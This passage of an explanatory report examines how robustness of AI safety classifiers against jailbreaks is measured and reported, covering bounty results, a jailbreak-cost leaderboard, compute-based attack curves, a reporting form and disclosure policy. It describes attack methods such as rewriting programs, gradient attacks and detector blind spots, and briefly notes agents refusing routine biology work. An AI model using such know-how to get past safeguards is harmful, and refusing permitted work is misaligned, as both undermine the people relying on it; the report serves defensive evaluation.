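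All four intervals overlap, so the ranking by robustness is uncertain. The final system has the lowest rate and the separate classifiers have the highest, but the final system's interval extends above the separate classifiers' rate.

Two rates can differ even if their intervals overlap, so comparing the systems directly is useful. The separate classifiers and the final system together had 14 serious bypasses, and the final system received 22% of their combined queries. If the two were equally robust, the final system would have about three of the 14 bypasses on average, and would have one or none about 15% of the time. The same calculation for the exchange classifier and the separate classifiers gives 25%. Neither result is strong evidence of an improvement.

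There is slightly better evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps. The three newer systems, which do this, had eight serious bypasses in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If all four systems were equally robust, the newer three would do at least this well between 4% and 5% of the time. That is suggestive, but grouping systems after seeing the results gives more chances to find a pattern.

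The compute saving is much more certain because it doesn't depend on a handful of events. The final system uses 3.5 units of compute for every 100 the separate classifiers use, and no plausible measurement error would reverse that. Anthropic greatly reduced compute and found no sign that robustness had suffered, although it can't rule out a decline with only one bypass in the final test.

The improvement in refusals depends on which earlier figure is used for comparison. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. In their own table, the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the two systems in between refused less than the final one.

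### Why the rates are hard to compare

The attackers faced different tasks as well as different classifiers. Besides changing the guarded models, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions before testing the cascade and the final system. They also raised the maximum bounty to $35,000, increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks and gave participants practice questions with marking guides. They argue that the guarded model makes little difference, because earlier results showed that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. They may be right, but the other changes could also have affected the results.

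Some of the changes probably made the attackers more effective, which would make the later systems look weaker. Another may have made them look stronger. Participants originally spent credits on queries and later had free access. If free access led them to send more careless queries, the number of bypasses per thousand queries would have fallen without any improvement in the classifier.

The number of queries also depends partly on the classifier under test. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out those using the programme for something else. This filter is sensible, but it may exclude more people when a classifier refuses fewer queries, which would lower the total.

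Bypasses by the same person may not be independent either, since someone who finds a weakness can use it in several successful attacks. If that happened, the correct intervals are wider than those in the table.

The times to discovery have similar problems. The final system's one serious bypass took 30 hours to find, which Cunningham and colleagues note is the longest minimum time for any of the four systems. But the shortest of 13 discovery times will usually be shorter than a single discovery time, even if the systems are equally hard to beat. The 30 hours also exclude the time spent by participants who failed. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system in total, which is a better estimate of the effort per serious bypass than 30 hours, though still a very uncertain one.

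A universal jailbreak here is one that gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found none in 198,000 queries to the final system, compared with four in 695,000 queries to the separate classifiers. At the separate classifiers' rate, 198,000 queries would produce an average of 1.1 universal jailbreaks, and none about 32% of the time, so the final system could be no better at stopping them.

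A longer test would narrow the uncertainty. If red-teamers sent 300,000 new queries without a serious bypass, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.01 per thousand on the final system's rate, which is the lower end of the interval for the separate classifiers.

A larger sample of the same attackers doesn't show how the system would fare against different ones. In the bounty programme, participants sent 569,000 queries to the cascade of two language models, and none of their jailbreaks got it to answer every question in detail similar to an unguarded model's. By the rule of three, the rate of such jailbreaks should be at most one per 190,000 queries. Yet experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The two results are consistent because the limit applied only to bounty participants and the methods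 they used. But a company that reported only the bounty result would have given customers the wrong impression.

### The probe on recorded exchanges

Cunningham and colleagues also tested an activation probe by itself on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, only slightly more than against a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, which costs far more to run. All the classifiers used thresholds that flagged 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

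The researchers left out exchanges from anyone whose work they had used in training, which makes the comparison more convincing. But these were recorded attacks, so nobody had tried to beat the probe.

With 7,000 exchanges, the interval around 1.4% is narrow, roughly 1.1% to 1.7%. The live test of the final system produced one serious bypass, and its interval is very wide. It is less precise, but it is the test that provides evidence about adaptive attackers.

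The two results also use different units, so the nearly 2,800-fold gap between the probe's 1.4% and the final system's 0.0051 serious bypasses per thousand queries (about 0.0005%) is not a like-for-like comparison. A single harmful answer counted as a success against the probe, whereas a serious bypass had to answer at least six questions. The final system's live rate also includes every query that red-teamers sent while developing their attacks.

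The 1,736 hours of live red-teaming tested the whole final system, not only its probe. A second-stage classifier helped decide every exchange that the probe escalated, and the guarded model could also refuse. A company that copied only the probe therefore couldn't claim the red-teaming results.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

The nonprofit FAR.AI measures robustness in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them publicly known, into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. In June and July 2026, FAR.AI ran all 1,500 against four leading models.

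The requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per area and continued only with attacks that succeeded on at least half.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-chosen attacks | Cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
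|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The costs for Grok and Gemini are FAR.AI's spending on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Allowing for chance in how many it found, Grok's cost could be about $45 to $75 and Gemini's about $180 to $470. These ranges don't overlap, so the ranking of these two models is much more certain than the ranking of Anthropic's four systems.

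These costs are for random search, which poorly represents how a skilled attacker works. The red-teamer's choices became universal jailbreaks 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. The red-teamer's time would add to the cost, but an attacker who already knows what tends to work would need to try far fewer combinations.

The $14,200 is a lower bound because the result is censored. No attempt succeeded, and dividing the cost by zero successes would give an infinite price, so Timm and colleagues divided by 3.0 instead, using the rule of three. They are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. This bound applies only to attackers who search FAR.AI's collection of techniques at random. The collection allows more than 100 million combinations, and 1,000 failures are compatible with up to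 0.3% of them working, or about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

The test also excluded every adaptive method, meaning any that revises an attack in response to the target, because such methods were too expensive to run across so many requests. Timm and colleagues note that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, on which fixed attacks stop making progress. By the definitions used here, the leaderboard therefore measures how models do on a large fixed set of attacks. The two weaker models clearly fail, but the results can't show how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would fare against an attacker who studied them.

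*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the ranking as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". FAR.AI calls the set of attacks a minimal standard and says that a model that meets it isn't necessarily secure, but one that fails lacks defences that other developers already use.

Some of the publicity overstates the results. The announcement describes $58 as enough to get harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area, and none was universal in biology. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says in a subheading that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". That is true of universal jailbreaks, but when the researchers repeated each request ten times without a jailbreak, GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to comply with one of the 72 cyber requests, although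 the automated grader could have been wrong.

Compared with human labels, the grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of harmful ones. If it missed that share for every attack, a jailbreak that actually worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more universal jailbreaks than FAR.AI found.

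The leaderboard tests whole services, but it includes one result that is informative about classifiers: how often each service rejected a plain harmful request before the model wrote anything. Gemini's service rejected at least 97% of biology requests and at most 3% of requests in other areas. Grok's rejected more than 80% of biology requests and at most 39% of requests in other areas. Biology was also the only area in which random search found no universal jailbreak on either model, which is consistent with the checks in front of the model stopping the attacks. Other defences can work too, since GPT-5.6 Sol's service rejected few chemical or explosives requests in advance and still had no universal jailbreaks.

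### How assumptions change the price

FAR.AI's simple average treats every universal jailbreak as a separate find, although an attacker may need only one and many of the jailbreaks are near-copies. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost to an attacker who tries combinations one at a time until one proves reliable. It is roughly

cost = price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

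This attacker tries each combination on eight requests and drops those that work on fewer than half. It tests the rest on 103 requests, enough to tell with reasonable confidence whether a combination works at least 75% of the time. The estimate also rises if the successful combinations are variations on the same idea, because there are then fewer separate weaknesses to find.

| Cost of a universal jailbreak in chemistry | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
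|---|---|---|
| Attacker who screens combinations first | $102 | $307 |
| Attacker who gives every combination the full test | $719 | $3,300 |

The models and the attacks are the same in both rows. Breaking Gemini costs about 11 times as much in the second row only because the attacker is less efficient. Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini under every set of assumptions that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the costs.

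The ranking of areas for a single model is less stable. By the simple average, cyber was Grok's weakest area, at $24 per universal jailbreak. For the attacker who screens first, cyber was the most expensive of the four areas where Grok broke, at $206, and chemistry was the cheapest. A developer who wanted to fix the weakest area first would therefore start with cyber under the first estimate and chemistry under the second.

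Much of the estimated cost of a jailbreak comes from checking that it works. When the researchers required a jailbreak to work on a larger share of requests, the estimated cost fell, because although fewer jailbreaks qualified, the attacker needed fewer requests to confirm each one. A real attacker who needs two answers and can tell whether they work wouldn't pay for 103 tests.

Timm and colleagues recommend using the dollar figures to compare models, not to estimate what a real attacker would pay. The figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they leave out the risk of losing an account.

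### Counting computation instead of money

*Risk Under Pressure* measures an attacker's effort in floating-point operations, so changing prices don't affect the result. The researchers ran attacks of up to ten steps on 200 harmful requests from one benchmark and added up the computation used by the target model, any attacking model and the automated judge. Their "risk-compute curve" plots the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded against the average computation spent per request.

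To summarise a curve, they report the computation needed to succeed on half the requests and the average efficiency, which is the area under the curve divided by the total computation. A high average efficiency means the attacker gets many successes with little computation.

The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight chat model. One unit of computation is a trillion operations.

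| Attack | Success rate within ten steps | Computation to succeed on half the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made jailbreak templates | 94% | 22.8 |
| A program that rewrites the request after each failure | 97% | 38.9 |
| A gradient-based attack | 73% | 399.7 |

The rewriting program had the highest success rate, but the templates reached the halfway point with about 40% less computation, so an attacker with limited computing power might prefer them. The gradient-based attack had the lowest success rate and used by far the most computation.

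The choice of attack can also reverse a comparison between models. The rewriting program needed 44.8 units of computation to break half the requests on a safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B, compared with 31.3 on the ordinary version. The gradient-based attack broke half the requests on the safety-trained version after 189 units but never broke half on the ordinary one. A developer who tested with only one of these attacks could draw the wrong conclusion about whether the training had helped.

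When an attack succeeds on fewer than half the requests, *Risk Under Pressure* records the computation needed as infinite. This result is censored, so "more than the amount used" would be a better description. The gradient-based attack on the ordinary Qwen3-4B had succeeded on 36% of requests when it ran out of steps, and a longer attack might well have reached 50%.

An average over all requests can also hide a weak area. Within a single model, the computation needed varied by a factor of up to about five between categories of harm. A company worried about one kind of misuse should ask for the curve for that category.

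An attack can take more computation per success because the model is larger, even if it doesn't take more attempts. Under the gradient-based attack, the largest Qwen2.5 model took 20 times as much computation per success as the smallest, mostly because it has 14 times as many parameters. Each step of the attack therefore takes roughly 14 times as much computation, and only a factor of about 1.4 comes from needing more steps. Someone who attacks a model through its developer's service pays per query instead, and may find that the larger model costs hardly more to break.

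## Reporting which property was measured

In the worked example, the detector missed 2% of recorded attacks, skilled people beat it on 45% of goals, and account bans cut that rate to 20%. A company that can choose which figure to publish will be tempted to publish only the 2%. A standard reporting form makes this harder because readers can see which results are missing.

Developers already have a reporting standard for a related kind of test. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), developed in consultation with 23 experts, sets out what developers should disclose when they test whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three leading models with that standard and found that each included useful details that the others left out. Developers also need a standard for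 reporting how well a classifier stops people from using the capabilities that STREAM covers.

### A form with three blocks

The form below has separate blocks for cost, accuracy and robustness. All three must describe the same version of the detector at the same threshold. If the company hasn't run a test, the entry reads "not measured", because readers might overlook a blank. The last column shows example entries for the detector in the invented announcement, based on the results of the worked example and other invented details.

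| Block | What to state | Entry for the invented detector |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version and settings | Detector 1.0 on guarded model 3, with the threshold set to flag about 0.1% of harmless traffic |
| | Date of tests | June 2026 |
| | Events that require a new test | A new detector or guarded model, a changed threshold, a new language or type of customer, a newly published jailbreak that works, or six months without a test |
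| Cost | Unit and baseline | Computation, compared with the guarded model alone |
| | Traffic and result | 0.75% extra on ordinary chat, 4.5% extra on biology customers' traffic |
| | Delay and memory | Not measured |
| Accuracy | Data source | 1,000 plain harmful requests written by experts, 20,000 new harmless exchanges, 2,000 recorded attacks |
| | False-positive rate | 0.12% (95% interval 0.08% to 0.18%) |
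| | Miss rate, plain requests | 1.0% (0.5% to 1.8%) |
| | Miss rate, recorded attacks | 2.0% |
| | Overlap with training data | No exact copies, but 31 of the 50 attack techniques appear in the training data |
| Robustness | Threat model | An outsider with no inside knowledge who wants a harmful answer to one particular request |
| | Feedback | Attackers see each answer or refusal, but no score |
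| | Attackers and budget | Skilled people and a search program, with 50 messages per goal |
| | Successes, people | 18 of 40 goals (about 30% to 60%), compared with 38 without the detector |
| | Successes, program | 12 of 40 goals (about 17% to 47%), compared with 36 without the detector |
| | Best method on hidden goals | Worked on 13 of 20 |
| | Whole system with bans | People succeeded on 8 of 40 goals, the program on 3 |
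| | Prompt injection | Not measured |

The two compute figures differ because the detector's first stage, a probe, escalates 5% of ordinary chat but 30% of the biology traffic to the second stage, which needs 15% as much computation as the guarded model.

If the company releases the repaired detector as version 1.1 before running another adaptive test, the detector's result on the old attacks (88 of 90 blocked) belongs in the accuracy block, and the robustness block must read "not measured". The company can attach the version 1.0 results if it labels them as such.

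*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening biology work planned by AI agents, is a good example of careful reporting. The system refused none of 288 legitimate research plans. The researchers report a 95% upper bound of 1.03% on the refusal rate and add that it holds only if the plans are independent. Their record also shows that the system narrowly missed a 1% target, which required 299 plans without a refusal. But the record's "pass" field uses a looser criterion, so someone who read only that field wouldn't know that the system missed the target.

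### Five claims rewritten

The company can now replace its slogans with sentences from the form. The last row is about another company, whose small test gave skilled people one hour and 50 messages for each of ten goals.

| Typical claim | What the tests support |
|---|---|
| "Adds under 1% to costs" | Version 1.0 added 0.75% to the guarded model's computation on ordinary chat and 4.5% on biology customers' traffic. We did not measure delay. |
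| "99% accurate" | At its release threshold, version 1.0 missed 1% of 1,000 plain harmful requests and flagged 0.12% of 20,000 ordinary exchanges. |
| "Blocks 98% of known jailbreaks" | Version 1.0 flagged 98% of 2,000 recorded attacks that used 50 techniques. Its training data included 31 of those techniques. |
| "Robust to jailbreaks" | Skilled people with 50 messages per goal got harmful answers for 18 of 40 goals. People of equal skill succeeded on 38 without the detector. |
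| "No successful attacks found" | Skilled people failed to get a harmful answer for any of ten goals in ten hours. They might still succeed on up to about 26% of similar goals. |

If ten attempts to attack a classifier all fail, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is still 26%. A company may not want to print that figure next to "no successful attacks", but without it readers can't tell a short test from a thorough one.

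Anthropic's claims about Fable 5 vary in how much they specify. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for the model "at the time of writing". This claim includes the kind of jailbreak and the date, and lacks only the attackers and their budget. In the same post, Anthropic wrote that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This claim is harder to use because it omits what the testers tried and how often they succeeded.

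Whether a universal jailbreak is found can also depend on who looks for it. Timm and colleagues tried their 1,500 combinations of known techniques on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that a universal jailbreak did get the same model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, the nonprofit that carried out the unsuccessful search. The two findings don't conflict, but a buyer who heard only "no universal jailbreaks found" would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

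### How one score or chart can mislead

Buyers like a single score because it lets them rank products. A reviewer might compute one for each detector by averaging three numbers: 100 minus the percentage the detector adds to costs, its accuracy, and the percentage of goals that skilled attackers failed to achieve.

| Detector | Cost score | Accuracy | Goals on which attackers failed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
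| P | 99 | 99 | 40 | 79.3 |
| Q | 75 | 97 | 66 | 79.3 |

The detectors tie on the average score, although attackers beat P on 60% of goals and Q on 34%. A company with several other safeguards might choose P, while one that relied on the detector alone should prefer Q. Neither can make that choice from the average alone. Other weights would break the tie, but the reviewer cannot choose weights that suit both companies.

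A chart that keeps cost separate can still mislead, for example if it shows the first two columns of figures below with the vertical axis labelled "robustness". The middle row is the detector from the form, and the other two rows are invented for comparison.

| Detector | Added computation | Recorded attacks blocked | Goals on which skilled attackers failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0.1% | 98% | 20% |
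| Cascade | 0.75% | 98% | 55% |
| Large separate classifier | 25% | 99% | 75% |

On the chart, the three detectors lie on a nearly flat line, so the large classifier looks like a waste of money, but the last column doesn't support that conclusion. Real detectors might not follow the pattern in that column, since the evidence that more computation improves robustness is mixed, but a chart of recorded attacks can't show whether it does. The vertical axis should be labeled "recorded attacks blocked".

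Reporting two numbers side by side is often enough to distinguish two properties. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, using a paired metric for missed threats and refusals of routine biology work. The agents missed many concealed threats and also refused a lot of routine work. A single score could have hidden either problem. In the same tests, the providers' own filters blocked so many requests that only a fraction reached the agents. A report should therefore identify which component refused, or readers may attribute a filter's decision to the model.

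### GovAI's seven recommendations

The research organisation GovAI proposed something similar for biology in June 2026. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which has not gone through formal peer review, makes seven recommendations:

1. Report safeguard performance on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each biological risk category and the false-positive rate on harmless prompts.
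2. Standardise reports of robustness, including how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once they have.
3. Report on each major deployment separately, because a developer may offer the same model with different safeguards.
4. Specify how the safeguards must become stronger as the model gives more help with biology, even within one capability tier.
5. Report how new findings lead the developer to reassess and update the safeguards.
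6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable.
7. Add other oversight if those researchers get a model with looser restrictions.

The first two recommendations, like the form, keep benchmark results separate from robustness. Under the third, a developer may need several copies of the form for one model. *BioSecBench-Refusal* supports this by arguing against holding a public consumer chatbot to the same standard as a platform for verified life scientists.

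GovAI also sketches how evaluators could combine results into composite "safeguard levels". These could help officials who need a yes-or-no decision, provided that a deployment must meet a minimum in every category to reach a level. If a good benchmark result could make up for a poor adaptive test result, the levels would have the same fault as the reviewer's average.

A shared standard will be easier to write for benchmarks than for robustness. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) makes no claims about which combination of safeguards works best, because measuring how well they resist novel attacks is still an active area of research. Until researchers agree on a method, a full description of each robustness test is more useful than a grade.

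### Fable 5's safety margin

In its account of its cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic is unusually open about its choice of how many harmless requests to block. For Fable 5, the company made its "safety margin" much larger than in any previous launch.

Suppose a classifier gives each request a score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 adds a margin. Both thresholds block a harmful request that scores 0.9, but if an attacker rewords it and the score falls to 0.4, only the lower threshold blocks it. The lower threshold also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.2 and 0.5.

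But the attacker can keep rewording. If one version scores 0.1, it gets past both thresholds. The width of the margin doesn't measure how hard that version is to find. If the detector has a blind spot, such as an unusual format in which everything scores 0.01, the margin makes no difference there. Anthropic's claim that the margin "helps mitigate jailbreaks" is plausible, but only an adaptive test at the chosen threshold could show how much it helps.

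Anthropic has also moved the boundary in the other direction. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that a retrained biology classifier had cut the number of requests passed to a less capable model by about 85% in its testing. It also says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that people could use for harm. Both claims are about accuracy. Anthropic says it requires its classifiers to resist jailbreaks, but the announcement gives no result from adaptive attackers for the new version, so the form's entry for adversarial robustness would have to be "not measured" until the company published one. The 85% reduction isn't a sign of weakness, because a retrained classifier can get better at recognising harmless questions without missing more harmful ones.

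### How much harm a jailbreak could do

Anthropic has published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each step to be several times more serious than the last. A jailbreak's level is based on the sum of its scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability, the same four qualities that the Frontier Model Forum's draft rating covers.

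If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is automatically rated level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with the software vulnerability Log4Shell. A jailbreak that got a model to find it in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be rated level 0. The ratings differ because the consequences differ, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

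The scale therefore mostly measures consequences and gives little information about how well a classifier resists attack. Skilled people might need 5,000 hours to find a level 4 jailbreak in one classifier but only an afternoon to find 20 level 1 jailbreaks in another. Judged by the levels alone, the first classifier would seem worse.

Discoverability comes closest to a measure of robustness. A technique that is public, or so easy to find that it is effectively public, gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work gets zero. However, under the draft a technique can also get zero because a trusted person who reported it has kept it confidential. If that person published it, the score would rise even though the classifier would be just as hard to beat.

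A report needs to include both the number of messages people had and the severity of each success. In the worked example, people succeeded on 18 goals, and the form records how many messages they had. If it also recorded a severity level for each success, the company would know which of the 18 to fix first.

### An example safety case

Someone still has to decide how many successes on the form are too many for a release. One way to justify that decision is with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. It distinguishes cases that rest on a model's inability to do harm from cases that rest on safeguards.

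*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked on with outside researchers, is a case of the second kind. It describes a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice with less than $30,000 to cause large-scale harm. The developer must show that, with safeguards, the model does not raise the expected harm above a set limit. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says the aim is to connect test results to decisions instead of offering "a patchwork of disconnected evidence".

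The developer first measures how long red-teamers take to get answers to harmful requests. Experts write a representative set of these requests, and a curve for each red-teamer shows how many requests they have fulfilled after a given number of hours. Partly helpful answers earn partial credit.

The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would leave red-teamers with less time to look for weaknesses. Red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty for each ban. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which sets the penalty. If someone fulfils 30 requests in ten hours, would have been banned four times, and would need five hours to replace each account, the developer records 30 hours: ten hours of work plus 20 hours of penalties.

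An "uplift model" then converts time into risk. It assumes that safeguards reduce harm by making misuse take longer, so that more people give up. If *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage from a successful one, and *P* the average chance that an attempt succeeds, then

extra risk = a × D × (P with the guarded model − P without any model)

Suppose 20 people a year try to cause a particular kind of harm, and anyone who completes the necessary work has a 5% chance of success. The work takes 20 days with an unguarded model and 120 days with no model. With the guarded model, it takes 20 days plus 50 days spent evading the safeguards.

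| Situation | Days needed | Share of people who persist that long | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 120 | 4% | 0.04 |
| Guarded model | 70 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Unguarded model | 20 | 60% | 0.60 |

The guarded model adds 0.06 successes per year, and the unguarded one adds 0.56. If the developer's limit is 0.1, it can release only the guarded model. But if 15% of people, rather than 10%, would persist for 70 days, the guarded model would add 0.11 and exceed the limit. The decision therefore depends as much on an expert's guess about how many people would persist as on the red-teaming. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, and suggest cautious estimates, though too much caution could cause false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

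The safety case also covers the period after release, when the developer keeps red-teaming and commits to correcting the deployment within a month if it expects the risk to exceed the limit. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless, so a month would be enough time to respond. It would not be enough if a jailbreak let someone cause serious harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem.

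A score on recorded attacks couldn't replace the red-teaming results in this argument, because it doesn't measure how long a person takes to get past the safeguards.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

In the European Union, some of this reporting supports legal compliance. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which concerns the few companies with the most advanced models.

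The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to use safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. Developers must also test how well the measures work under such pressure, and how thoroughly they must test depends on how much their case for release relies on those measures. An accuracy score on a fixed test set is therefore unlikely to be enough for a developer whose case relies on a classifier.

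Before release, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model. The parts most relevant to classifiers are:

- every safety measure, how it meets the robustness requirement, and its limitations
- all evaluation results relevant to serious risks, including how the developer ran and scored each test
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the access and resources that internal and outside testers had
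- the foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold

The last item resembles the form's list of events that require a new test. Developers must also update the report if, for example, the model's capabilities change, a serious incident occurs, or better test methods appear. For their most capable models, they must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

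The code is less specific than the form about attackers. It doesn't define "sufficiently robust", and it doesn't require companies to report the number of messages per goal or the feedback that attackers received, although a good description of the test would include both. It is more precise about people who might steal a model. One threat it defines is a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. A similar definition for jailbreakers would make companies' reports much easier to compare.

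The code advises giving evaluation teams access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which would let them run the unprotected control. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most kinds of evaluation.

### Disclosure and secrecy

A developer might object that detailed reports help attackers, and for some details the objection is strong. A working jailbreak, the exact wording of a successful prompt or a description of the format in which a detector fails would save an attacker most of the work. Even Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require a company to publish a weakness before fixing it.

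An attacker learns much less from the entries on the form. Reading that skilled people succeeded on 18 of 40 goals within 50 messages tells an attacker that the detector can be beaten, but not how. The entries can still help attackers, who may choose the product with the worst figures. But attackers can also find weak products by trying them, while buyers rarely have the time or permission to attack every product they want to compare.

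Secrecy also protects companies from embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI found that the methods and results of many biological risk tests were very opaque, and it doubts that concern about dangerous information fully explains this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that companies may fear lawsuits, since a written record of a known risk could help someone prove negligence. Requiring companies to write "not measured" in untested blocks won't remove that incentive, but it lets readers see what a company hasn't tested.

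Publishing totals is one compromise, although a total can hide a serious weakness. The 18 successes could be nine of 20 goals in each of two subjects, or 18 of 20 in cybersecurity and none of 20 in biology. Attackers could use a full breakdown to find the weak area, so a company might instead publish its worst result without naming the subject: "In at least one area, people succeeded on 90% of goals." It could give the full breakdown to outside evaluators in confidence.

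Reporting totals can also stop developers from identifying particular tasks in a test and optimising for them. SecureBio, which evaluates models for biological risks, gives developers overall summary statistics for this reason. It also generally withholds the solutions to its private evaluations.

Under the EU code, the AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets a summary if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the developer can remove anything from it that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Outside evaluators decide whether to publish their findings, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow.

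According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the Anthropic and OpenAI bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent. Its newer programme for Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks has no such agreement, and researchers can publish after coordinating the timing with the company. Both authors have experience of these restrictions, and FAR.AI tests models for developers, so they aren't neutral. Still, Anthropic's newer programme shows that a bounty programme can work without requiring permanent silence.

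Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements that keep prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks, notify every affected company, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. Computer security has had a similar arrangement since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began to accept reports of vulnerabilities. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process.

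Confidential checks are useful to the public only if the evaluator can say something specific afterwards. For the invented detector, an evaluator could publish a statement such as "We chose the attackers and the 20 hidden goals, examined every answer counted as a success, and confirmed the figures in the robustness block for version 1.0. The company paid us but could not change this statement." A buyer would then know who had checked the 45% figure and how, while the statement would give an attacker almost no information.
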